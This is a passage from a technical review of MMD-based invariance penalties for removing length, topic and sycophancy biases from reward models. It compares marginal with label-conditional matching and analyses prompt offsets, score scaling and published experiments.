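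Makar and D'Amour saw the reversal in chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on a sample in which 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Without a penalty, the network used signs that a patient was a woman as evidence of pneumonia, but with a marginal penalty it used them as evidence against it.

When the text causes the label, marginal matching works better than conditional matching. Veitch and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict whether readers found a review helpful, again with sentiment as $Z$. Marginal matching made the classifier less sensitive to adjectives and gave the best accuracy on test sets where the association between sentiment and helpfulness differed from that in training. The unpenalized classifier did worse than chance on the test set where this association was most strongly reversed.

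This last experiment is the closest of them to preference data because Veitch and colleagues created the association by setting different vote thresholds for counting positive and negative reviews as helpful. Sentiment thus affected the recorded label directly, just as length affects the recorded preference if annotators favor long answers.

They also used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. The label again causes the text, because annotators wrote the second sentence to fit an assigned label, and they often used words such as "not" when they had to write a contradiction. Veitch and colleagues grouped the examples by label and by the presence of a negation word, and measured accuracy in the worst group. Label-conditional matching raised it substantially and lowered overall accuracy slightly, while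 marginal matching did not improve worst-group accuracy. At very high weights the label-conditional penalty also failed, because the classifier gave every example the same label.

The pattern is consistent across these experiments, and *DISCO* (2025) proves a similar result for a later method that conditions on the label but replaces the MMD with distance correlation. Under its causal model, independence given the label removes the spurious and indirect effects on the prediction. However, each example in all of this work had a single input and its own label, rather than a preference pair.

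### When length sways the annotators

Annotators read two responses and then pick one, so in ordinary preference data the text causes the label. If length itself also influences the pick, the label is a collider with two causes, quality and length, and conditioning on it opens a path between them. The following argument, which Wang and colleagues do not make, applies the theorem of Veitch and colleagues to reward models.

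Suppose a response has quality $q$, which is 1 (good) or 0 (bad) with equal chance, and that it is long or short with equal chance, independently of $q$. Annotators like quality, but they also like length:

| Response | Chance that annotators choose it |
| --- | --- |
| Good, long | 0.9 |
| Good, short | 0.6 |
| Bad, long | 0.4 |
| Bad, short | 0.1 |

The ideal reward is simply $r = q$. It does not depend on length, so it is counterfactually invariant. Its averages are:

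| | Long | Short |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All responses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Chosen responses | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Rejected responses | 0.14 | 0.31 |

The value 0.69 is $0.9/(0.9+0.4)$, and 0.86 is $0.6/(0.6+0.1)$. Length doesn't help a short response win, so a short winner is more likely to be good than a long one. Label-conditional matching therefore penalizes the ideal reward, while marginal matching does not.

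Long responses score about 0.16 lower on average than short ones in both subsets, so a length bonus of 0.16 would equalize the averages. With a wide kernel, which mostly compares averages, the label-conditional penalty would favour that bonus. This is still better than no penalty, because a reward proportional to the chance that annotators choose a response, measured on the same scale, would give length a bonus of 0.6. Label-conditional matching would remove about three quarters of the annotators' bias towards length but discourage removing the rest.

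Anthis and Veitch analyze a parallel case, in which a court predicts reoffending from records where race affects whether a crime leads to prosecution, but not whether a person commits one. The recorded label is then a biased measurement of the true one, and they show that counterfactual fairness corresponds to demographic parity in that situation. Wang and colleagues' diagram has much the same structure, with a true reward and a human label that $Z$ also affects. Anthis and Veitch checked the result on census income data with a simulated protected group. With biased labels, their counterfactually fair predictor satisfied demographic parity to within 0.001 but missed equalized odds by 0.09. When the association came from selection on the label instead, it satisfied equalized odds to within 0.003 but missed demographic parity by 0.13.

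### Does a pairwise label fit the theorem?

The theorem concerns one text with one label, but a preference label belongs to a pair of responses. Whether annotators choose a response depends on the other response in the pair, and the table of probabilities above does not show this dependence.

However, a simple pairwise rule produces nearly the same chances. Under this rule, annotators always choose the better response, break ties in quality by choosing the longer one, and toss a coin if the two are still equal. Against a random rival, a good long response then wins 87.5% of the time, a good short one 62.5%, a bad long one 37.5% and a bad short one 12.5%. Among the chosen responses, quality averages 0.70 for the long ones and 0.83 for the short ones, so being chosen is still a collider when responses are compared in pairs.

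The whole gap comes from pairs of unequal length, where every short winner is good but a third of the long winners are bad. When both responses are long or both are short, length cannot influence the choice, so there is no distortion. A dataset whose pairs are closely matched in length would therefore have less of a collider problem, even if its annotators strongly preferred long answers.

Pairs also weaken the case for label-conditional matching because "chosen" only means better than the other response in the pair. In the bank example, conditioning on repayment compares applicants who are alike in the respect that matters, but chosen responses can differ a great deal in quality. The chosen response to a hard question may be poor, and even the rejected response to an easy one may be excellent.

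### When the feature follows the label

Fawkes and Evans give a rule for what to condition on that also covers cases outside the diagrams of Veitch and colleagues. An invariant score is independent of $Z$ given a set of variables if that set blocks every non-causal path between $Z$ and the score and contains no variable that is both downstream of the text and affected by $Z$. An annotator's choice is downstream of the text, so including it violates the second condition whenever $Z$ could have influenced the choice.

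In Wang and colleagues' sycophancy test, the flattering prefix could not have influenced the labels, because they added it after the labels were fixed. They added it to the chosen response in 80% of pairs and to the rejected response in the rest. This creates a path from a response's content to its label and from the label to the prefix, and conditioning on the label blocks that path.

Suppose every chosen response is correct, every rejected one is wrong, and a reward scores 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward averages 0.8 among responses with the prefix and 0.2 among those without, although the prefix has no effect on it. Marginal matching would penalize it heavily, while label-conditional matching would not penalize it at all. In the experiment, label-conditional matching also reduced use of the sycophantic phrase much further than marginal matching did.

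The same reasoning applies if annotators judge accurately but longer responses tend to be better. Suppose that in the 100 pairs from the start, perfect labellers preferred the long response 70 times because it was better. A reward of 1 for the better response and 0 for the worse averages 0.7 for long responses and 0.3 for short ones, so marginal matching penalizes it. Label-conditional matching doesn't, because every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0. Both kinds of matching penalize the crude reward model that looks only at length, since it scores long and short responses differently, even among chosen responses.

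For length, the choice depends on why annotators prefer longer responses, which the preference data alone do not show. If they favour length for its own sake, the theory supports marginal matching. If they judge well and longer answers tend to be better, it supports label-conditional matching, at least to the extent that the label captures quality. Both effects are probably present in real annotations, in which case an ideal reward violates both conditions. A developer could test which effect is larger by asking annotators to compare responses that differ in length but not in content. If they prefer the longer version, the labels are biased towards length itself.

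### A reweighted penalty

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, proposed a third option for data in which the label and the feature jointly cause the input, as disease and sex do in an X-ray. They first weight the examples so that the label and the feature become unrelated, and then apply marginal matching to the weighted data. An example with label $y$ and feature value $z$ has the weight

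$$u(y,z) = \frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)},$$

which is below 1 for common combinations and above 1 for rare ones. The same weights apply to the main loss and to the MMD.

In the sycophancy test, pairs with the prefix on the chosen response would each get a weight of 0.625, and pairs with it on the rejected response a weight of 2.5. The two kinds would then have equal total weight, and a reward that depends only on correctness would average 0.5 both with and without the prefix. Reweighting removes the objection to marginal matching in this case, and it also avoids splitting each batch by label.

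Makar and colleagues tested the method on the pneumonia task, again with few healthy women in the training data. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a network scores a random pneumonia patient higher than a random healthy one. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5.

| Training method | Sex unrelated to disease at test | Same association as in training |
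| --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Weights only | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Marginal MMD | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Label-conditional MMD | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Weights and marginal MMD | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Label-conditional matching is the theoretically correct form here too, but it did no better than marginal matching. Makar and colleagues suspected that dividing the batches had made its MMD estimates unstable, and the later study by Makar and D'Amour supports this. With batches of 64 images, the label-conditional MMD on the training data poorly predicted its value on new images, and the network kept some of its dependence on sex. The reweighted penalty was more reliable. Makar and D'Amour suggest trying it if the label-conditional MMD differs greatly between training and validation data.

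The weights make the estimates noisy when some combination of label and feature is very rare, because a few examples then get very large weights. Makar and colleagues used only a binary feature, but for a feature with more values they suggest summing over pairs of groups, as Wang and colleagues do for length bins, or using the HSIC.

Reweighting doesn't solve the collider problem. In the example of annotators who like length, the weights would make long and short responses equally likely to be chosen. The ideal reward would then average 0.42 for long responses and 0.58 for short ones, so it would be penalized, and the penalty would again favour a bonus for length. Makar and colleagues write that their results extend to other causal structures as long as the association is purely spurious. The example meets that condition as Veitch and colleagues define it, since the label depends only on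 quality and length, so the extension must also require that the feature not bias the label. Discarding pairs until long responses win half the time has the same effect as the weights. A developer who balances a preference dataset this way and then applies marginal matching could penalize an unbiased reward model.

Training on generated pairs avoids the choice between the penalties because it changes the text itself instead of comparing groups, but it has a similar problem. Srivastava and colleagues note that when a language model rewrites an answer to improve one real quality, it may also change spurious features, which could become systematically associated with the better answer. This is one reason their method includes tied pairs. A reward model that has learned to reward bullet points should learn from these ties to give them no credit in an irrelevant answer.

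### The topic-shortcut test

Wang and colleagues compared the two forms most extensively on a task they call concept bias, in which a model uses the topic of a review as a shortcut for predicting its sentiment. They took the data and measures from *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models for Text Classification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023). Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark which reviews on Yelp, IMDB and Amazon mention topics such as food, music or size. They then filtered the training data so that reviews mentioning a given topic all had the same sentiment.

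Wang and colleagues turned classification into preference learning by making each review a prompt to classify the text as negative or positive. The correct word was the chosen response, and the other was the rejected one. They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the correct answers, trained reward models with and without a penalty, and then trained the policy with PPO. The results are for the final policy's answers.

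The measure of bias, Bias@C, compares accuracies:

$$\text{Bias@C} = \big(A^{+}_{\text{topic}} - A^{+}_{\text{no topic}}\big) - \big(A^{-}_{\text{topic}} - A^{-}_{\text{no topic}}\big),$$

where $A^{+}$ is the accuracy on reviews that are really positive and $A^{-}$ the accuracy on those that are really negative. If mentioning food makes the model 10 points more accurate on positive reviews and 9 points less accurate on negative ones, the bias is 19. A positive value means that the topic pushes the model toward the answer "positive".

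| Topic | No penalty | Label-conditional | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price (Yelp) | 18.88 | 0.52 | 6.86 |
| Service (Yelp) | −15.54 | −0.61 | −3.56 |
| Food (Yelp) | 7.31 | 0.71 | −0.86 |
| Music (IMDB) | 13.49 | 2.86 | 9.52 |
| Acting (IMDB) | −20.94 | −7.68 | −13.24 |
| Comedy (IMDB) | 20.09 | 7.99 | 12.41 |
| Size (Amazon) | −4.05 | −2.37 | −1.58 |
| Color (Amazon) | 15.48 | 2.45 | 3.93 |
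| Style (Amazon) | −10.16 | −0.70 | −1.49 |

Both penalties brought the bias closer to zero for all nine topics, and label-conditional matching brought it closest for eight of them. The effects on accuracy were less consistent. The next table shows accuracy averaged over each dataset's three topics, with equal weight for reviews that mention the topic and reviews that don't.

| Dataset | No penalty | Label-conditional | Marginal |
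| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp | 69.6% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| IMDB | 74.1% | 59.1% | 87.9% |
| Amazon | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.8% |

Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which label-conditional matching removes more bias and marginal matching preserves more accuracy, but only the IMDB results clearly show it. On Yelp the two forms were about equally accurate, and on Amazon label-conditional matching was more accurate by over 20 points.

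The IMDB result for label-conditional matching is also weaker than it looks from the bias scores alone. The model's average accuracy fell from 24 points above random guessing to 9, a drop of about 60%, while its average bias fell by about two thirds. Much of the reduction in bias could have come from the model getting worse at the task, since a model that guesses at random has a bias of zero.

A policy can also have a low bias score even when the topic strongly affects its accuracy. On Amazon reviews, the policy with marginal matching was right on 72.2% of reviews that mentioned style and 38.3% of those that didn't, yet its bias was only −1.49. Bias@C subtracts the change in accuracy on negative reviews from the change on positive ones, so equal changes cancel out.

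The most serious doubt is about the baseline. Zhou and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a much smaller model, on their filtered IMDB data with no correction. It was 88% to 91% accurate, and its bias scores of 5 to 9 were lower than those of Wang and colleagues' marginal model on each topic. The data preparation may have differed in detail, but an 8-billion-parameter model that has already trained on the correct answers should not fall to 74% on this task. A topic shortcut worth 19 points or less also cannot easily explain why accuracy on Yelp was only 70% without a penalty and 97% or more with one. Something else probably went wrong in the baseline's training, and the penalties may have helped by fixing that.

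Some of the signs are odd too. Both teams describe filtering that tied acting and style to positive reviews, so a model that learned the planted shortcut should have a positive bias on both topics. But without a penalty, the scores were −20.94 for acting and −10.16 for style. The table gives one figure for each topic and method, with no range over repeated runs, so it's hard to tell how much of this is noise.

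Another problem with the comparison is that the two forms used different penalty weights. Label-conditional matching used 0.1 on Yelp, 0.3 on IMDB and 0.1 on Amazon, while marginal matching used 0.5, 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues report only these final values. Plotting bias against accuracy over many weights for each form would show whether one is better or whether the two ended up at different points of a similar trade-off.

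The theory doesn't clearly favour either penalty here. The filtering selected reviews by sentiment and topic, so under the theorem, the penalty should compare reviews of the same sentiment. But "chosen" in this test means correct, not positive, and neither penalty separates the reviews by sentiment.

Label-conditional matching might have removed more bias with a smaller weight simply because it makes the topic's effect on scores easier to detect. The topic is part of the prompt, so the chosen and rejected responses always share it. Suppose the reward model scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones −1 for most reviews, but is more confident when a review mentions food and scores them 2 and −2. The average score is 0 whether or not the review mentions food, so a marginal penalty can respond only to the wider spread, which contributes little if the kernel is wide. A label-conditional penalty compares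 1 with 2 among the chosen responses and −1 with −2 among the rejected ones, so the difference is clear at any reasonable bandwidth.

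## Comparisons within a prompt, pooled scores and reward scale

The preference loss compares responses to the same prompt, while each bin in the MMD penalty pools responses to many prompts. This mismatch matters because a policy only chooses among responses to one prompt, and two responses to one prompt often share a bin. Wang and colleagues don't discuss the mismatch or mention adjusting scores for the prompt. Most of this section's argument is derived from the form of their loss. The derivation can show what the loss permits, but not how often training produces it.

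### A preference for length that both penalties miss

Suppose a coding prompt has responses of 400 and 600 words, and a factual prompt has responses of 20 and 40 words. The reward model scores the longer response to each prompt 1 and the shorter one 0. The two length bins are divided at 100 words.

| Response | Bin | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, 600 words | Long | 1 |
| Coding, 400 words | Long | 0 |
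| Factual, 40 words | Short | 1 |
| Factual, 20 words | Short | 0 |

Each bin contains one 0 and one 1, so the marginal penalty is zero. If annotators chose the longer response both times, every chosen response scores 1 and every rejected one scores 0, and the label-conditional penalty is zero too. Yet the longer response still scores higher in every comparison. At $\beta = 0.1$, if the two responses to a prompt start out equally likely, the optimal policy produces the longer one $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as often.

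Finer bins would separate these four responses but would only partly solve the problem. Suppose the score is proportional to how much longer a response is than the average response to its prompt. The correlation between score and length is then 1 within each prompt, but across all responses it is the square root of the share of length variance that lies within prompts. If coding answers are nearly always long and factual ones nearly always short, that share might be 10%, and the pooled correlation would be only 0.32.

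### How prompt offsets can lower the penalty

The reward model can also change the pooled distributions without changing any comparison, by adding an offset $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. This offset changes the marginal penalty but not the preference loss. It also leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because it multiplies the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ of every response to a prompt by the same factor $e^{b(x)/\beta}$, which cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

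We can add a third prompt to the example, a request for advice, with a 60-word response that scores 0 and a 150-word response that scores 1. The short bin now contains 0, 0 and 1, and the long bin contains 0, 1 and 1. With a bandwidth of 1, the biased squared MMD is 0.087. Lowering both coding scores by 0.5 makes the two bins' average scores equal and reduces the penalty to 0.017, but the longer response to each prompt still scores 1 higher than the shorter one.

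In some cases offsets can remove the penalty completely. Write the logarithm of a response's length as $L_x + d$, where $L_x$ is the typical value for the prompt and $d$ is the response's own deviation from it. Suppose both are normally distributed and independent, with variances $V_b$ between prompts and $V_w$ within them. A reward model that gives a bonus of $w$ per unit of $d$ can add an offset that falls as $L_x$ rises:

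$$r = w\,d - c\,L_x, \qquad c = w\,\frac{V_w}{V_b}.$$

The covariance of $r$ with log length is $wV_w - cV_b = 0$. For normal variables, this implies independence, so the marginal penalty is zero for any choice of bins and kernel. If 10% of the variance lies within prompts, $c$ is a ninth of $w$.

Both examples rely on some prompts having longer responses than others. But offsets can weaken the penalty even when every prompt has one short response and one long one, by blurring the distributions. Suppose short responses score 0 and long ones 1, and the model adds a random, normally distributed offset to each prompt. With a bandwidth of 1, the true squared MMD is 0.79 without offsets, 0.18 if the offsets have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.01 if they have a standard deviation of 3. Label-conditional matching has the same weakness. (The biased estimate resists this a little in small bins,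 because its error grows as the scores spread out.)

If annotators tended to choose longer responses, reducing the length bonus raises the preference loss, while changing the offsets does not affect it. This is a reason to expect training to lower the penalty by changing the offsets. But the same network weights produce the offsets and the length bonus, so training may well change both.

Offsets are large in existing reward models. In *Poolwise*, a study of how well reward models select responses across prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that 34% to 64% of the variance in their scores was between prompts. The share was about zero for human ratings on the same prompts, which suggests that the models' offsets don't reflect real differences in quality. Wang and colleagues don't report how their penalty affected the between-prompt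 share.

### When the prompt determines the spurious variable

The prompt determines some spurious variables, such as the topics in the sentiment test and the age, race and gender groups in Wang and colleagues' appendix on demographic bias. One offset for each group can then shift all of that group's scores.

Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 3 and 1 when the patient is white, and 1 and −1 when the patient is Black. Adding 2 to every score in the second group makes the two score distributions identical and reduces the marginal penalty to zero, but it does not change the optimal policy for any patient.

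Marginal matching can also miss unequal treatment. For example, if the question is whether to prioritize a patient for a kidney transplant, a reward model could score "yes" 1 and "no" 0 for white patients and do the reverse for Black patients. Both groups have the same scores, 0 and 1, so there is no penalty.

Label-conditional matching demands more. If the chosen responses have the same average score in both groups, and so do the rejected ones, then the average margin between chosen and rejected must also be the same. Offsets cannot change a margin. Suppose the scores are 3 and 1 in one group and 1 and 0 in the other, so the margins are 2 and 1. The best single offset adds 1.5 to the second group, which still leaves a gap of 0.5 among the chosen responses and another among the rejected ones. With a wide kernel, the smallest penalty that such offsets can reach is

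$$\frac{(\text{difference in average margins})^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

The condition concerns the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, though, not between "yes" and "no". If annotators chose "yes" for white patients and "no" for Black patients with the same medical record, the biased reward model above would satisfy label-conditional matching. Equal margins also aren't always desirable. If the questions about one group are harder to judge, a good reward model should be less confident about them.

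These derivations bear on Wang and colleagues' demographic scores, because a small penalty is weak evidence that the reward model treats the groups alike.

### Shrinking the scores

With a fixed bandwidth, the penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. In the earlier example, the two short responses scored 0 and 1 and the two long ones scored 1 and 2, which gave a biased squared MMD of 0.43 with a bandwidth of 1. Dividing all four scores by ten cuts it to 0.01 without changing any ranking.

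If the reward model is accurate, shrinking its scores increases the preference loss. For example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88% accuracy when the scores of the two responses in every pair differ by 2. For a reward model with that margin and accuracy, dividing the scores by ten raises the average preference loss from 0.37 to 0.62.

But training without a penalty has already found the scale with the lowest preference loss, so shrinking the scores slightly barely raises that loss, while the penalty starts to fall at once. Suppose this model's scores have a squared MMD of 0.05 with a wide kernel, and that shrinking is the only way to reduce it. A penalty weight of 1 then shrinks the scores to 83% of their original size, a weight of 10 to 39%, and a weight of 100 to 7%. The model still ranks 88% of the pairs correctly at every weight. A real reward model can instead lower the penalty by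 not using length, and once the distributions match, shrinking no longer lowers the true penalty. Shrinkage is therefore most likely when the model cannot easily separate length from quality.

Reward scale matters because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the length bonus of 0.85 from the 100 pairs made a padded answer about 4,800 times as common as a plain one. Dividing all scores by ten reduces this ratio to 7/3. The policy would then write much shorter answers, although the reward model would prefer length in exactly the same comparisons. The policy would also learn less of everything else the model rewards. To separate the effect of a correction from the effect of scale, Lamparth and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of the scores before and after any correction. Wang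 and colleagues do not report it.

Some PPO software divides rewards by their standard deviation during training, which would undo much of the shrinkage. Wang and colleagues don't say whether theirs did.

A more direct remedy is to divide the scores by their standard deviation before computing the MMD, or equivalently to make the bandwidth proportional to the standard deviation. Shrinking all the scores then leaves the penalty unchanged. However, the training software has to differentiate through the standard deviation. If it treats the standard deviation as a constant, each step still pulls the scores together, and the pull gets stronger as they shrink because the bandwidth shrinks with them. The standard deviation of pooled scores also includes the prompt offsets, so the model could lower the penalty by spreading the offsets out. The typical size of the margins within pairs would be a safer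 measure of scale.

### Hard questions that deserve long answers

Veitch and colleagues call their procedure "overly conservative" when there is a common cause of the kind their theorem rules out, because it then discards more information than it needs to. The difficulty of the question can be such a cause.

Suppose all answers to hard questions are long, all answers to easy questions are short, and the long answers score 1 less on average because people and models make more mistakes on hard questions. This gap exists even though the reward model gives no weight to length. Lowering the offsets of the easy questions by 1 would satisfy the marginal penalty without harm. Adding a bonus of 1 to every long answer would also satisfy it, but would teach the policy to pad its answers.

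The penalty can also remove credit that a long answer deserves. Suppose one prompt asks for a proof, and a complete long answer scores 1 while a short sketch scores 0. A second prompt asks an easy question, and its two short answers score 1 and 0. The only long response scores 1, while the three short ones average 1/3. The model could close this gap by reducing the credit for completing the proof, or by lowering both proof scores by 1, which makes both averages 0 and keeps the complete proof ahead. Offsets can therefore preserve a legitimate preference for length just as they can hide a spurious one, and the penalty does not distinguish between the two.

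Other length corrections have done this kind of damage. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that tested two of them, balanced training data and a separate output for length. Both reduced the correlation between reward and length, but both also lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response.

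Lamparth and colleagues note that overcorrection can occur because a correction is too strong or because it removes something that matters. To tell which, they suggest applying only a fraction of the correction and measuring the true quality of the resulting policy. If some fraction beats no correction, the full correction was merely too strong, but if none does, the feature carried real information. A developer could vary the weight of the MMD penalty in the same way, provided the scale of the scores stays fixed.

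### Pooled and within-prompt correlations in practice

Lamparth and colleagues tested another length correction on this point. Post-hoc reward calibration, a method from Huang and colleagues, leaves the reward model unchanged but fits a smooth curve of score against length over many responses and subtracts the curve's value from each score. Lamparth and colleagues had a small language model write 64 responses to each prompt, fitted the curve on some of the prompts, and tested it on the rest. They used five reward models and two sets of prompts, AlpacaEval (general requests) and GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems).

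On AlpacaEval, the pooled correlation between score and length, averaged over the five models without regard to sign, fell from 0.316 to 0.037. By that measure the correction had almost eliminated the bias. The correlations within prompts were different:

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
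| Llama-3.1 RM-RB2, 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork V2 Llama, 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork V2 Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

All four newer reward models ended with negative correlations on AlpacaEval. Three had started positive, and the fourth became more negative. On GSM8K, all five models ended with positive correlations.

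Simple algebra offers a likely explanation. If the curve is a straight line, its slope is a weighted average of the slope within prompts, $s_w$, and the slope between prompts, $s_b$. Subtracting it leaves a within-prompt slope of

$$\frac{V_b}{V_b + V_w}\,(s_w - s_b),$$

where $V_b$ and $V_w$ are now the variances of length itself. If prompts with long responses also tend to get high scores, the correction is too strong within each prompt and the remaining slope is negative. This would fit AlpacaEval. In mathematics, harder problems probably have longer solutions and lower scores, which would make $s_b$ negative and leave a positive slope, as on GSM8K.

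The corrections affected response quality modestly. Lamparth and colleagues used each corrected model to pick the best of the 64 responses, and compared these picks with the uncorrected model's. On AlpacaEval, the length-adjusted win rate was significantly below 50% for two models (48.7% and 48.2%), significantly above 50% for two, and about 50% for one. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points for one model and changed by 0.6 points or less for the others.

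They also tested a correction from Fein and colleagues, which finds a direction in the reward model's internal features that separates long from short responses to the same prompt, and removes it. On AlpacaEval, this moved the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models without changing its sign for any of them. It also did better in selection, with win rates above 50% for four of the five. The two methods differ in other ways, but the result supports measuring length bias within prompts.

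The MMD penalty might behave differently from post-hoc calibration, which can only subtract a function of length and cannot adjust offsets. The re-test shows that bias within prompts can be larger than before even when the pooled correlation is near zero. The informative test for an MMD-trained reward model is to rank several responses to the same prompt, and Wang and colleagues included such a test for length.

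### Centring by prompt

Subtracting each prompt's average score before computing the penalty removes the offsets, but is not enough by itself. In the example of the coding and factual prompts, the centred scores are 0.5 and −0.5 in both bins, so the penalty is still zero.

Lamparth and colleagues centre both the feature and the score when they measure how much a reward depends on a feature. Applying this to the MMD penalty means binning responses by how much longer or shorter they are than the average response to their prompt. The 40-word and 600-word responses then share a bin and both score 0.5, while the other two score −0.5. With a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is 0.79, so the penalty now detects the length rule.

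Preference data usually have two responses per prompt, so the centred scores are plus and minus half the margin. With two bins, "longer" and "shorter", marginal matching requires the longer response to win as often as the shorter one, and by the same margins. Label-conditional matching requires chosen responses to win by the same margins whether they are longer or shorter. The choice between the two still depends on why annotators prefer longer responses. If annotators chose the longer response in every pair, label-conditional matching has no shorter chosen responses to compare with the longer ones.

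Centring also removes the effect of the question's difficulty on average scores, since both responses answer it. It does not remove common causes that differ between the responses, such as how much each writer knows.

The main drawback is that the penalty becomes stricter about legitimate preferences for longer answers. The reward model can no longer keep a complete proof ahead of a sketch by lowering both scores, because centring cancels the change. A developer would have to exempt prompts that call for long answers, or let the treatment of length depend on the prompt. Lamparth and colleagues describe a reward model that learns how much length should count for each prompt. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting policy's responses won 37% of the time and lost 28% of the time against an ordinary policy's, and they were shorter on average.

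Race, like any other variable that the prompt determines, becomes zero everywhere when centred, which leaves nothing to match. Centring only the scores still works with label-conditional matching, which then compares margins across groups.

Replacing a reward model's scores with centred ones can also worsen selection from a pool of responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski centred the scores of six reward models by subtracting the average score of 12 separately generated responses to each prompt. They then selected the top 30% of a pool of responses to 378 prompts, as a developer might when choosing training data. For all six models, human ratings of the selected responses were 0.07 to 0.33 points lower on a 0 to 4 scale than with the original scores, although the rankings within each prompt had not changed. Human ratings in this dataset differed between prompts, and the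 offsets removed by centring partly reflected those differences.

A developer can avoid this loss by centring the scores only when computing the penalty and leaving the model's output unchanged. The result even supports doing so, because the uncentred penalty can change the offsets in ways that make scores less comparable across prompts.

If ratings are available as well as preference pairs, they can also fix the offsets directly. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average rating as well as the differences within the prompt. At the larger of two model sizes, the responses selected by this model were rated 0.12 points higher than those selected by a model trained on the differences alone, but its accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). Fixing the offsets would prevent a reward model from using them to evade an MMD penalty.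 But if hard questions really do get worse answers, it would also prevent the model from using them to satisfy the penalty harmlessly, which would increase the pressure to change the weight on length.

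## Measured effects on length and sycophantic phrasing

A developer who adds the MMD penalty ultimately cares about how the policy behaves. Wang and colleagues tested the penalty's effect on response length by training more than a hundred policies, and its effect on sycophantic phrasing by planting a stock phrase in the training data. Another team has since compared the penalty with its own method.

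### The length test

In the length experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on the chosen responses in AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and preference data. They trained reward models starting from the fine-tuned model, then trained policies against those reward models with PPO.

The experiments with label-conditional matching used 15 reward models, one for each combination of three bin counts (10, 20 and 30) and five penalty weights (0.1, 1, 3, 10 and 100). Running PPO on each model at four values of $\beta$ from 0.003 to 0.1 produced 60 policies. The 56 baseline policies used an ordinary reward model with a plain length penalty, and covered the same four values of $\beta$, two learning rates and seven penalty strengths. The plots also include marginal matching, but without a separate count of runs.

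A judge compared each policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned model it started from, which gave the policy a score:

$$\text{score} = 50 + 100 \times \frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons. A policy that wins 40% of them, loses 30% and ties the rest scores 60. The more usual win rate counts a tie as half a win and would be 55% here, so this score doubles the distance from 50.

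A high score proves little by itself, because judges often favour longer responses too. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used the same score but plotted it against each policy's average response length to compare methods at equal length. The best runs form the Pareto front. A run is on the front if no other run has both shorter responses and a higher score.

In Wang and colleagues' plots, a smoothed curve through the runs was higher for both forms of matching than for the baseline, and the Pareto front was also better with the penalty. They did not tabulate these results, so there are no figures for how much better the policies were or how much shorter their responses became. They also don't name the judge or give $N$ for this test. With 500 comparisons, the score of 60 in the example would have a standard error of 3.7 points, so a gap of a few points between two runs could easily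 be due to chance.

The design also gave the penalized runs an advantage. A front shows only each method's best runs, and the penalized runs came from 15 reward models, while the baseline runs apparently shared one. If the quality of a trained reward model varies by chance, the best of 15 will on average be 1.7 standard deviations better than a single one, even if the penalty has no effect. The smoothed curve agrees with the front and is less affected by this because it averages over runs, but it still depends on whether the one ordinary reward model was typical.

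The baseline's length penalties were probably weak as well. The strongest was 0.001 per unit of length, presumably per token. If the reward model gave a padded answer a bonus of 0.85, as in the example of the 100 pairs, and padding added 200 tokens, the strongest penalty would cancel only 0.2 of that bonus. Four of the seven settings, including zero, would cancel at most 0.002, and they account for 32 of the 56 baseline runs. The true bonus in this experiment is unknown, so the penalties may have mattered more, but a wider range of penalties would have made the baseline more convincing.

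Stronger length penalties can have a large effect. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) subtracted 0.001 per character from the reward, or roughly 0.004 per token. They used the corrected scores to label preference pairs, then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on them with DPO. With GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, the penalty made the policy's responses 28% shorter. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, while the unadjusted win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%. Whether this is an improvement depends on how length is adjusted for, so a comparison at equal length needs the underlying numbers.

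### Indifference to length or a preference for short responses

Wang and colleagues also looked at the reward models directly. They sampled 50 responses to each prompt, ranked them by reward, and plotted the average length at each rank. This test compares responses to the same prompt, so it avoids the problems of pooled scores. The line would be level if length had no relation to reward, whereas the top ranks would have the longest responses if the reward model favoured length.

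They report that reward models with higher penalty weights gave the top ranks to shorter responses, and interpret this as reduced length bias. This could mean that the top-ranked responses were only shorter than before, or that they were also shorter than average, in which case the model had begun to prefer short responses. In the discussion, they don't give a slope or correlation for any weight, identify a weight at which the slope is zero, or specify which form of matching the plotted models used.

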